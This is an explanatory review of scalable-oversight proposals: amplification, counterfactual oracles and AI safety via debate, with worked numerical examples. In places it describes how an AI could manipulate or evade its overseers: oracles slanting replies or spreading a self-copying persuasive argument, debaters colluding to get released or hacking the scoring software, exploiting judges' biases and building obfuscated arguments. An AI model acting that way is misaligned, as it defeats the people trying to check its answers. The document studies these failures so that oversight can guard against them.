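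Some skills can't be split into smaller tasks. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the example of translation. A person who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence, but may have no access to that knowledge except by using it, and so can't delegate parts of the job. Hubinger's design doesn't force people to split a question, so the translator can translate the sentence without help, but then consultation adds nothing and the model gets no better than the translator. A radiologist's reading of a scan may be similar. The method helps most when a question is hard because of the amount of work involved, as in the number puzzle, and least when it requires expertise learned from examples.

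### Errors in the parts

Suppose a question splits into 64 parts, the answer needs every one of them, and the oracle gets each part wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 parts are right is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so the answer will usually be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the number puzzle. Each additional level of splitting made answers slightly less accurate, because a right answer at one level depends on several right answers from the level below. The model was also always a little less accurate than the combination of expert and model it was learning to imitate.

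An obvious remedy is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. Evans and Schulman (2003) give the formula, in a paper on building reliable computers out of unreliable components. If each answer is independently wrong with probability a, and the vote itself goes wrong with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

(1 − ε)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + ε((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²).

With a = 0.02 and a perfect vote, this comes to about 0.0012, and the chance of getting all 64 parts right rises to about 93%. Other assumptions give much less encouraging results:

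| How the oracle answers each part | Error per part | All 64 parts right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2.00% | 27% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.12% | 93% |
| Majority of three, and the vote itself fails 1% of the time | 1.12% | 49% |
| Majority of three, and half of each copy's errors are common to all three | 1.03% | 52% |
| Majority of three, all errors common to all three | 2.00% | 27% |

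The vote itself can fail when the answers are paragraphs, because someone has to decide whether three differently worded replies agree. Evans and Schulman recall von Neumann's point that voting can't reduce errors if the vote fails one time in six or more.

Shared errors are the bigger worry. If a model has learned something false about a drug, three copies of it will all repeat the error and vote for it unanimously. The people in the tree have the same problem. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a clever argument that would convince a copy of himself to sabotage the group's work. The same argument would convince all ten copies if ten saw it.

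Christiano proposes splitting questions so finely that nobody sees the whole of a dangerous argument, then checking that the small pieces are harmless. He estimates that one full-time tester who generates a query every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random simple queries contain no successful attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between the attacks would start. With questions split this finely, the translator may no longer look at a whole sentence, so translations get worse. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this because he hopes the group could still learn to make good use of outside expertise.

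The 27% estimate is too pessimistic for many questions. A comparison of transport designs can still be good if the figure for one bus route is wrong, and people can notice when two replies contradict each other. In the puzzles, the expert program returned a question mark when the replies didn't fit together. If a check found and corrected nine errors in ten, the error rate per part would fall to 0.2%, and the chance that all 64 parts are right would rise to about 88%. So the reliability of the answer depends heavily on whether somebody can find the mistakes, including those that every copy makes.

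### Close answers and good answers

Hubinger thought in 2019 that building a distance measure for text would not be very hard. But the measure has to track quality. "Give 5 mg twice a day" and "Give 50 mg twice a day" differ by a single character, while two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence. A scorer that counts shared words would give the second proof a low score and take almost nothing off for the overdose. A language model could compare meanings instead, but that brings back the risk of judge hacking.

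If half the people who work on a medical question recommend surgery and half recommend a drug, the answer with the smallest average distance from theirs might be a compromise that none of them would endorse. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by training X to predict the text of the answer piece by piece. The score then depends on the probability the model assigned to the text people wrote. The model with the best score recommends surgery half the time and the drug half the time, and it also makes the same mistakes as people, equally often.

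When a model isn't capable enough to match the person exactly, what it gets right depends on the measure. In a 500-word answer, the conclusion may be only ten words. A weak model can learn the structure, tone and usual caveats, closely match the other 490 words, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Imitation can also keep a model from showing its full capability. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano distinguishes the ideal tree from what a real prediction algorithm would produce, and points out that the latter can't be more capable than the algorithm. His intuition was that it would probably be less capable. He expected better from a version in which a reinforcement learner maximises the rating it gets from a person who has consulted the system. Christiano and colleagues similarly expect that many important applications would learn a reward function from the person and copies of the model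 together, then train the model to maximise it.

That would make the reward depend on approval again. The judge would have much more help than a doctor with ten minutes to spare, but would once more be reading the answer that earns the reward, so a flawed answer could be rewarded if it was persuasive. Developers may therefore have to choose between matching and rating. Matching gives the oracle no reason to make its final answer persuasive, but may waste some of its ability. Rating uses more of that ability, but requires a judge who isn't fooled.

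### Manipulation between nested calls

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong gave Hubinger's entry $50 from the money for interesting ideas that don't quite work, and Christiano another $50 for his critique of it. The discussion began when Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to let the person ask the oracle subquestions during an erasure event. The oracle might choose its reply to a subquestion to make the person's final answer easier to predict.

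An example with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive could be. A person working on an erased question asks the oracle a subquestion, which has a 1% chance of being erased too. An honest reply would have a loss of 0.1 if scored, and would leave the person's final answer hard to predict, with a loss of 0.4. A slanted reply would have a loss of 0.3 if scored, but would steer the person to an obvious final answer, with a loss of 0.1. If the subquestion is erased, the person gets a colleague's honest reply instead.

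An oracle that optimises only the subquestion's score replies honestly, because 0.1 is less than 0.3. An oracle that minimises the two losses together compares

- honest: 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.401
- slanted: 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.4) + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.106

and slants its reply. The rarity of erasure events makes this worse, since the subquestion's own score hardly counts.

Another commenter on *Contest* described the extreme case. The oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should return this same argument. Whenever a person had consulted the oracle, the person's answer would then match the oracle's perfectly, so the design would reward the brainwashing answer described earlier.

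Christiano first replied that any counterfactual oracle that optimises more than its current score is a problem, since it could also try to make later questions easier. Wei Dai thought nesting was still worse, because a slanted reply to a subquestion improves the score on a question that somebody has already asked. Hubinger looked for a loss function that would remove the incentive.

He first suggested rewarding the oracle only when every subquestion in the tree is erased as well. Nobody would then read anything the oracle wrote, so it would have nobody to manipulate. But if each of seven questions has an independent 1% chance of erasure, all seven are erased on average once in 10¹⁴ attempts. Hubinger proposed to reduce this problem by making erasure more likely for deeper subquestions, or by giving larger rewards when they are erased. Wei Dai objected to the goal of erasing everything, because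 people would then have to work through the whole tree by hand, and its size grows exponentially with its depth. For the ten-level tree, one training example would take the full three million years. People would run out of resources long before that, so the oracle would be predicting unfinished work. Wei Dai asked what the recursion added, compared with predicting what some people would write after thinking normally for a while, and Hubinger conceded the point.

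His next attempt was to turn the tree into a zero-sum game. Let M′ be a copy of M, and let T be the set of erased questions in the tree, n in number. The loss on question Q becomes

L(Q) = d(H(Q|M′), M(Q)) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ d(H(Q′|M′), M′(Q′)),

where the sum runs over every other question Q′ in T. Each answer's loss is now its own distance minus the average distance of the others. If three answers have distances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, their losses are 0.3, −0.15 and −0.15, which add up to zero. If manipulation cuts all three distances to 0.1, the losses are all 0 and still add up to zero. Copies of the oracle therefore gain nothing as a group by making people more predictable. This was meant to block even cooperation without communication, in which each copy slants its replies because it expects the others, which reason the same way, to do so too.

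Hubinger had doubts about the fix as soon as he had written it down. It counts only the questions that happen to be erased. A more serious problem is that the subtracted term doesn't depend on M(Q). Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model according to how the loss changes when the model's answer changes, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect that, so the new loss would train exactly the same model as the old one. He concluded more generally that this kind of training doesn't distinguish a model that optimises one answer's score from one that optimises the scores of the whole tree. Testing might not distinguish them either. When someone asked about using a separate oracle for each subquestion, he answered that an oracle that values its copies' rewards and one that values only its own could look nearly identical on the training questions.

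Christiano thought the whole discussion addressed the wrong question. It relied on the argument that manipulation doesn't raise the reward, so a model that tries to get reward won't manipulate. He wanted an argument that some model with the desired property exists and that training will select it. Such an argument requires specifying how the training works. His default was to collect data and then pick the model that best predicts them.

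Suppose people write a thousand answers in January with the help of January's model, and developers then look for the model that best predicts those answers. A candidate that would give slanted replies to subquestions would not score better for it, because January's model supplied all the replies that people read. This is a much better defence than the zero-sum loss, since it rests on what the developers do. But it depends on the training method. Christiano noted that reinforcement learning applied to a model's internal steps might bring the situation closer to the one Armstrong had in mind.

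The defence covers how manipulation might start, but the self-copying argument could also appear by accident. If February's model produced it, people who consulted that model would write the argument down, and March's model would learn it from them. Whether it persists depends on the rule about smaller questions. People who answer the simplest questions don't consult the model, so they never see the argument, and the next model learns honest answers to those questions. People one level up then get honest replies, and each round of training removes the argument from one more level. This works only if the training data include enough simple questions, down to the bottom of the tree, and the model fits them well. Christiano and colleagues state a similar requirement for their own method, that the training questions must cover every subquestion people ask along the way, and the designers are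 responsible for ensuring this.

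## Debate between two oracles before a judge

Amplification has no special way of finding a wrong answer deep in the tree of subquestions, and that answer may never come up in training. Debate gives an opposing AI a reason to look for such errors. Two AI systems argue in front of a person, who decides which of them wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The paper compares the person to a juror who knows far less than the expert witnesses but may still be able to tell which of them has the better argument.

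### How the game works

1. Both debaters see the question, and each gives an answer without knowing the other's. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. Each can see everything the other has said.
3. The judge reads the answers and statements and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, for example 1 and −1. The judge can also declare a tie.

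In the designers' example, someone asks where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has nothing to add, Bali wins.

In training, one model can play both sides and improve by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. Irving described the rest of the process in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). As in RLHF, the rewards come from a second model that predicts human verdicts. After training, people can ask a question and take the model's first move as its answer. If the question is very important, they can also run some debates about it and judge those themselves. Irving regards the result as an oracle.

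The design depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a debater wins by being honest, which means giving the answer and arguments it has the best reason to think true. Nobody has to tell the debaters to be honest or assign one of them to lie. Two strong debaters would often open with the same true answer, because a debater who disagreed with it would lose.

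### A false sum

Suppose a judge wants the total of 1,024 numbers but has time only for a few additions and one look at the list. The true total is 50,000, but one debater, Alice, says it is 50,100.

Her opponent, Bob, asks her for the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512. The true sums are 24,000 and 26,000. If Alice gave both, the judge would see that they add up to 50,000, which contradicts her total, so at least one of her sums must be false. She says 24,100 and 26,000, so Bob picks the first half and asks her to split it again. If she had spread her error over both halves, Bob could have picked either. After ten splits, a single number is left. Alice says it is 140, the judge looks at the list and sees 40, and Bob wins.

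If Alice tells the truth, she can give the true sum at every step. Whichever sums Bob disputes, the last number will match the list, so he can't win with a false accusation.

Recursion would find the total by having copies of a model answer 2,047 questions, one for each number and one for each sum. The debate follows only one path through that tree, so it contains 21 claims, and the judge checks ten additions and one number. A path chosen at random would reach a single misstated number only once in 1,024 attempts. Bob reaches it every time because he knows which sums are false and earns his reward by exposing one.

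In the forum thread *AI Safety via Debate*, where readers questioned the three designers in May 2018, one designer said that a debater's ability to steer toward a buried error had been his main argument for debate. This ability is also why one debate can be evidence about arguments nobody made. If a strong opponent looks for the weakest part of an answer and still loses, the other parts are probably sound too.

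Some debates are much shorter than the matching recursion. If Alice claims that 97 is the largest number on the list, Bob can refute her in one move by pointing to a larger number. With recursion, a person who compares two numbers at a time would need ten levels of subquestions. Irving gives the example of a 300-page book with one malicious argument hidden in the middle. The opponent only has to find that passage, not review the whole book.

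Other questions suit debate badly. Debaters would need about 33 steps to settle the average height of everyone in the world by repeatedly splitting the population in half. Irving suggested instead picking one person at random and penalising the debater by the squared difference between the claimed average and that person's height. The best claim is then the true average, as with the scoring rules for the counterfactual oracle. Irving had no equally good answer for a forecaster who has studied years of weather records and feels that it will rain tomorrow. There may be no short argument for such a forecast, even if it is reliable.

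### What a judge with little time can settle

Complexity theory shows how far this method could go in principle if the judge can carry out any calculation of polynomial length, as the argument about HCH also assumed.

With one oracle and no opponent, such a judge can settle the questions in the class NP, which are yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. An example is whether a driver can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 kilometres. Finding a route may take an extremely long time, but once the oracle supplies one, the judge only has to add up the distances.

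PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If a board game's rules limit its length, whether the first player can force a win is typically a PSPACE question. One list of moves doesn't prove that the player can force a win, because the opponent might have replied differently. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

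The designers showed that if both debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE. The debaters use the same method as for the sum. Suppose the computer from the previous section, which runs for 2ⁿ steps, has a memory small enough for a debater to write out in full. Alice claims that the computer ends with "yes". Bob asks what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, any answer she gives must make her wrong about at least one half of the run. Bob picks a wrong half, and they repeat the process on it. For n = 40, only one step is left after forty rounds, and the judge can check it by applying the computer's rule. PSPACE is also the limit, because a computer with a polynomial amount of memory could work through every possible debate, one at a time, and find out who wins.

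Optimal play means that each debater always picks the move with the best guaranteed result, whatever the other does next. Bob therefore has to know what the memory really contained halfway through, which might require running half the calculation himself. The result also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. It shows how much a weak judge can check when the debaters can already work out the truth, but leaves open whether trained models will be able to work it out and whether people judge well enough.

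The method doesn't carry over neatly to events that involve chance. If Alice has to describe a typical run of 100 coin tosses, she can say that all of them came up heads. The odds against this are about 10³⁰ to 1, but no single toss is implausible, so Bob can't refute her by narrowing the dispute down to one. He could point to the total number of heads instead, but the designers doubted that such a revealing feature always exists.

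### An early test with images

In 2018, language models couldn't yet hold a useful debate, so OpenAI tried a version with small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had announced in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit beforehand.

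The players couldn't falsify pixels, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which true evidence to show. In most real arguments, a liar has more ways to mislead. Even so, the judge's remaining errors showed that the optimised debaters had found its weaknesses. With random pixels the errors had no obvious pattern, but in the debates they clustered on 8 and 9, the digits that liars could most easily pass off as true.

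### When criticism helps

The same thing can happen with the earlier judge who accepts a flawed but persuasive answer more often than the correct one. A critic fixes this only if the judge, after hearing the criticism, accepts the correct answer more often than any flawed one.

Suppose that the critic's best objection to the correct answer lowers its acceptance from 90% to 75%. The judge accepts a flawed answer 20% of the time if the critic finds the real flaw, and 80% of the time if the critic misses it and has to object to something else. If the critic finds the flaw with probability p, the judge accepts the flawed answer with probability

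0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

| Answer | Critic finds the flaw | Judge accepts after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 75% |
| Flawed, with a simple mistake | 60% | 44% |
| Flawed, with a mistake deep in a long calculation | 5% | 77% |

If the oracle can make only simple mistakes, it does best by giving the correct answer. If it can also produce the long calculation, it does best with that, even though the critic makes simple mistakes score worse than the correct answer. The break-even point here is only a little over 8%, but every kind of flaw has to clear it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes a measure that suits this case. It judges a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, because training will favour that answer.

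In the *AI Safety via Debate* thread, a commenter worried that criticism would do too much damage to correct answers that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose an honest debater supports an answer with ten estimates, each equally likely to be slightly overconfident or slightly underconfident. The chance that none is overconfident is 1 in 1,024. An opponent can therefore nearly always find an overconfident estimate to attack, and a judge who treats any overstatement as a refutation will reject the answer. If such attacks lowered acceptance of correct answers from 75% to 50%, the critic in the table would have to find flaws more than half the time to make up for it.

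One of the designers was fairly optimistic about fixing this. He suggested training a model to predict the outcome of a debate about each subquestion, so that the judge could weigh all ten estimates and not just the one being disputed.

The same commenter thought that short debates would favour answers that are easy to defend briefly. If asked to write software, the debaters might make it small and fast, because those qualities are easier to demonstrate than good design. Irving replied, in a comment posted by a colleague, that one could equally call this a bias toward answers people can be confident of. He cared more about whether the bias leads to misleading answers or only to less precise ones, such as "I don't know".

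### Whether the judge can settle the last step

OpenAI's researchers also played an informal game in which two people see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue, before a judge who can't see the photo, about which animal it shows. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won, because the two could narrow their dispute to a small patch of the image. But one pixel can't show whether an animal has whiskers, and the players might agree on every pixel while disagreeing about what the pixels depict. A judge who knows little about cats can't settle that disagreement, whereas anyone can read the number that ends the debate about the sum.

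A judge doesn't have to understand everything, however. In a debate about a long proof, the critic has to name the first faulty step and accept everything before it, so the judge checks only one inference. Someone who is told that all wugs are daxes, and that this is a wug, can conclude that it is a dax without knowing what either word means. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do this reliably when the argument is long and they dislike the conclusion.

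*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal debate between two people on a question from theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and mistook the liar for the honest debater, who never found out about the misunderstanding. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. One debate can't show how often judges misunderstand the question, but it does show that a debater has to know about a judge's mistake to correct it.

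During training, the judge is usually a model, which adds another difficulty. If scoring debates well requires human-level judgement, developers have to train a trustworthy judge before they can train trustworthy debaters. Irving hopes that checking whether one statement follows from another requires less than human-level judgement, but he calls the problem unresolved.

### Whether the honest side can find the flaw

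Letting one model play both sides is meant to make the debaters equally able, but a flaw can still be harder to find than to create. In Irving's example, a debater claims that there are no black swans and challenges the opponent to produce one. If there is only one black swan and the opponent can't find it, the first debater wins with a false claim. The short debates described earlier are especially vulnerable to this because they leave all the searching to the opponent.

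Debaters can also create private information. Alice might run a huge calculation before the debate and lie about the result, knowing that Bob has no time to check it. The designers suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it works. Bob could then see that Alice knows her claim is false, but he would still have to prove it to the judge. Irving hopes that interpretability research, which studies what activations mean, will eventually let debaters cite each other's thoughts as evidence. Access to activations doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater knows where the false step is.

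### Whether the debaters stay opponents

Two debaters whose rewards always add up to zero can't both gain by cooperating. The designers rejected rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then tell consistent lies and collect the reward together. Real rivals are often tempted to collude too. A participant in the *AI Safety via Debate* thread noted that if a company let two suppliers criticise each other's pitches, the suppliers might find it easier to collude and raise prices.

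A zero-sum reward prevents cooperation only between debaters whose sole goal is to win. Both debaters usually come from the same model, so if that model has acquired another goal, they probably share it. They might then work together to get released, whoever wins the debate, much like the two low-bandwidth oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message. They could also attack the scoring software so that it records a win for both of them every time. In principle, either debater could win by reporting the plan, but a debater that ranks the plan above winning would not report it.

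The debaters could also settle on the same wrong answer without colluding. If the judge already believes something false and no argument would change their mind, a debater who contradicts that belief will lose, so both debaters affirm it. Irving listed a milder version of this problem among the important open questions, asking whether debaters would be drawn to agree on a slightly wrong answer.

### Whether training reaches honest play

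Even if honesty is the best strategy, the debaters still have to learn it in training. Self-play had worked well for Go and other games, but OpenAI acknowledged that no theory guaranteed it would work for debate. In one possible failure the designers described, both debaters learn to be honest and, because neither lies any more, gradually forget how to expose lies. One then starts lying again and wins until the other relearns the skill. Developers can make this less likely by having the model also debate earlier versions of itself, including ones that lied.

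A losing debater also has a reason to gamble. Suppose it would win 10% of the time by arguing honestly from its current position and 30% of the time by confusing the judge. Training on wins and losses would then reward it for confusing the judge. Kovařík and Carey found that even their very simple model of debate includes incentives to confuse the judge or to stall. The designers considered replacing the win-or-lose verdict with a score anywhere between −1 and 1, which would penalize gambles that make the debater's average result worse. The judge's task would be harder, because it would have to decide how much better one side was.

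### Does debate select for persuasion?

Many early readers thought that debate would train models to be persuasive, whether or not they were right. In *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, Worley (2018) saw no convincing reason to think judges could reliably punish lying, and expected the training to produce systems optimised for winning. He also objected that debaters can't change their answers. In a debate between Alaska and Bali, if the debater who said Alaska realises halfway through that Hawaii is better than both, the rules still give the win to Bali.

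Irving's comparison with Go partly answers the point about Hawaii. Two players compete in each game, but over many games the players as a group learn which moves are best. A model that keeps losing with Alaska can learn to open with Hawaii, if the judge would prefer it.

The worry about persuasion is harder to answer. The designers proposed keeping statements short, so that manipulating the judge would take several statements and the opponent would have time to point it out. The commenter in the forum thread replied that this assumes the opponent can spot the same weakness in the judge, recognise the attempt to exploit it, and warn the judge before it succeeds. One of the designers largely agreed, writing that he was "not sold on debate as a defense" against such attacks and that short statements help but don't solve the problem.

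Irving and Askell gave a fuller reply the following year. They think debate amplifies the judge's existing inclinations, good or bad. In one experiment, employers responded at different rates to identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or Black. In a debate about such a résumé, one side could point out that the name shouldn't matter, and a judge willing to correct a bias would decide more fairly than before. But a judge comfortable with the bias would reward the debater who appeals to it, and the best strategy might then be quite malicious.

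They therefore expect debate to work only for judges above a certain level of ability. The invented figures show how it could fail for weaker judges. Suppose a judge likes a flawed conclusion so much that they accept it 78% of the time even after the critic has shown them the flaw. They accept the correct answer 75% of the time, so the flawed conclusion beats it however good the critic is.

According to this reply, debate does select for persuasion, but the most persuasive answer is also the true one if the judge is good enough. Irving and Askell say the idea of a threshold for judge quality is an intuition, and they don't know whether people meet it. Later tests gave some encouraging evidence. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Irving wanted such tests to be as hard on the judge as possible, with debaters learning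 all they can about how the judge thinks, including biases they might exploit. He thought it might be better not to use debate if it turned out to be safe only when developers hid this information from the debaters.

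## Arguments too long to check, and the protocols designed for them

The proof that debate can settle every question in PSPACE assumes that both debaters play perfectly. To see how honest debaters would do without perfect play, OpenAI's researchers had people debate hard questions in the second half of 2019, and changed the rules when a dishonest tactic worked. They fixed several problems this way but couldn't fix one, which has since led other researchers to design new protocols and prove theorems about them.

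### How dishonest debaters won

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which one expert honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. They took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and a small improvement over unaided judges wouldn't show that.

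The first debates had few rules, and even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably tell who was right. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating their most convincing point. When an honest debater asked whether an answer would still hold if an iceberg's density varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and added an unrelated question. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made only true claims within that breakdown. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent their turns attacking such an argument than when they made their own case.

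So the researchers had both debaters present an argument of at most 250 characters at the same time, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater could accept or contest an objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. For example, a debater might claim there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7) because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Both counts are right if "between" includes the endpoints, but then the total counts 5 twice. If the second range leaves out 5, the addition is valid but the second count is wrong. A dishonest debater can use one meaning to defend the counts and the other to defend the addition. In the physics debates, terms such as "the iceberg's displacement" had several reasonable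 meanings, and 250 characters were often too few to settle on one.

### Questioning a copy that can't see later moves

The researchers' solution was cross-examination. The rules require saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know what has happened since, and show the judge its answer. A copy asked what "between 5 and 10" means has to answer without knowing which part of the argument is under attack. The honest debater then disputes the count if the answer leaves out 5, or the addition if it includes 5. If repeated questioning produces different answers, the judge can see the contradiction.

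Because developers can copy a model but not a person, the researchers gave human debaters a rule that relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there.

Cross-examination also lets debate settle more questions in theory. In the PSPACE proof, Alice has to write out what a computer's memory contains halfway through a calculation. If the memory is too big to write out, she can only describe it vaguely, which lets her fill in the details later to suit herself. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice about one memory cell at a time, so she has to commit to all of them from the start. This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of questions whose "yes" answers may have exponentially long proofs.

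The result again assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes that Bob can predict Alice's answers because they are copies of the same model. But a copy that works on its own side of the argument may not know what the other has worked out. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, though this was an impression from their own debates, not a measured gain in accuracy.

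They also doubted that training would converge under this rule, and suspected that the game has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater wants to give answers its opponent can't predict, but its own copies must all give the same answer. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. Teammates who choose at random will often choose different moves, but if they don't choose at random, the other team can predict them. Another worry was that judges assume at least one debater is perfectly honest. Such a judge may reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for lying less, which could make honesty hard to learn gradually.

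### When nobody can find the false step

In the earlier debate about a sum, Bob wins because he can add up the numbers and see which half is wrong. In one of the physics debates, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that water would squirt further from one pipe. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

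In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, and a few false steps are enough to make the argument fail. But the argument has too many steps to search, and neither debater knows which ones are false.

Suppose an argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps being true, and exactly one is false. If Bob picks a step at random, he finds the false one 0.1% of the time. The rest of the time, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins. The table compares this with an argument that has 100 false steps.

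| Steps checked at random | Chance of finding an error if 1 step is false | Chance if 100 steps are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 22 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 950 | 95% | 100% |

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. An honest debater may also need 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent can say, "There's a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds an error, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge accepts the opponent's complaint, long but correct arguments lose. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because a false conclusion would require many errors.

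Cryptography provides a simple example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work for long, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find.

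They were more worried about the physics questions, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the ones they studied. To build one, a debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater says the answer follows from this claim, then supports the claim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false but plausible things that almost any answer follows. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

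The honest arguments for the same questions also had dozens of parts, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a part to favour the honest side. This is because experts may know an answer through concepts and intuitions built up over years, whereas a layperson needs every step spelled out. Experts can be right to feel 90% sure without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure.

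Barnes and Christiano think the problem also limits amplification, which relies on similar trees of subquestions. If the debaters can carry out only polynomial-length calculations, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, whose "yes" answers have proofs short enough to write out and check with some random sampling. This is far less than PSPACE or NEXP.

### Writing out the whole argument

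A theorem about debate can show that honest play wins, that the debaters and the judge have enough computing power for it, or that training will lead models to play honestly. The PSPACE result shows only that honest play wins, and it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, reduces the work required by no longer narrowing the dispute down. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and names a false step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step argument, Bob can check every step himself, so he finds the error without guessing. The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Even an opponent with far more computing power can't force the honest debater to exceed that limit.

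The same person may answer the same question differently on different days, so the protocol treats each judgment as a probability, such as a 70% chance that a person would call a step reasonable. It also requires the argument to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no such probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × ε. An answer that depends on the average of 1,000 judgments has a K of 1. If the answer requires all 1,000 to be favourable, K is at least 630, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that all are favourable to 37%.

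K matters because the judge has to detect any error large enough to change the answer. Telling a probability of 50% from one of 60% takes roughly 100 human answers, while telling 50% from 51% takes roughly 10,000. The method therefore needs many more human answers if small errors have large effects.

So the honest strategy wins here, with reasonable effort if the full argument is short enough to write down. Often the argument is too long. One that splits ten ways at each of ten levels ends in ten billion steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short even when the version that people can judge is too long for the AI to produce. The debaters can then explore only part of the long version, which brings back the risk of obfuscation. The theorem also doesn't show whether training would find the honest strategy.

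### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to exploring part of the argument, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, instead of finding the error. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Before the first round, Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is yes. A trusted random device draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small bonus if the result matches her answer. Each round then goes like this:

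1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The random device picks one of these combinations, and the verifier works out whether the claim would be true in that case, counting true as 1 and false as 0.
5. If Alice said "too low", she gains this number minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she said "too high", she gains the estimate minus the number. Bob loses whatever she gains.
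6. Alice picks a subclaim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the estimate for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose the claim is true and Alice knows it, but Bob has dishonestly given it a probability of 0.4. Alice says "too low" and offers three true subclaims, any two of which establish the claim. If Bob now admits that all three are true, the draw gives 1 and Alice gains 0.6. To avoid this, he has to leave a 60% chance that at least two are false. His best option is to give a 60% chance that exactly two are false, with each pair equally likely, and a 40% chance that all three are true. Each subclaim then has a 0.6 probability of being true. Alice gains nothing on average in this round, but whichever subclaim she picks next, the judge finds it true and she gains 0.4.

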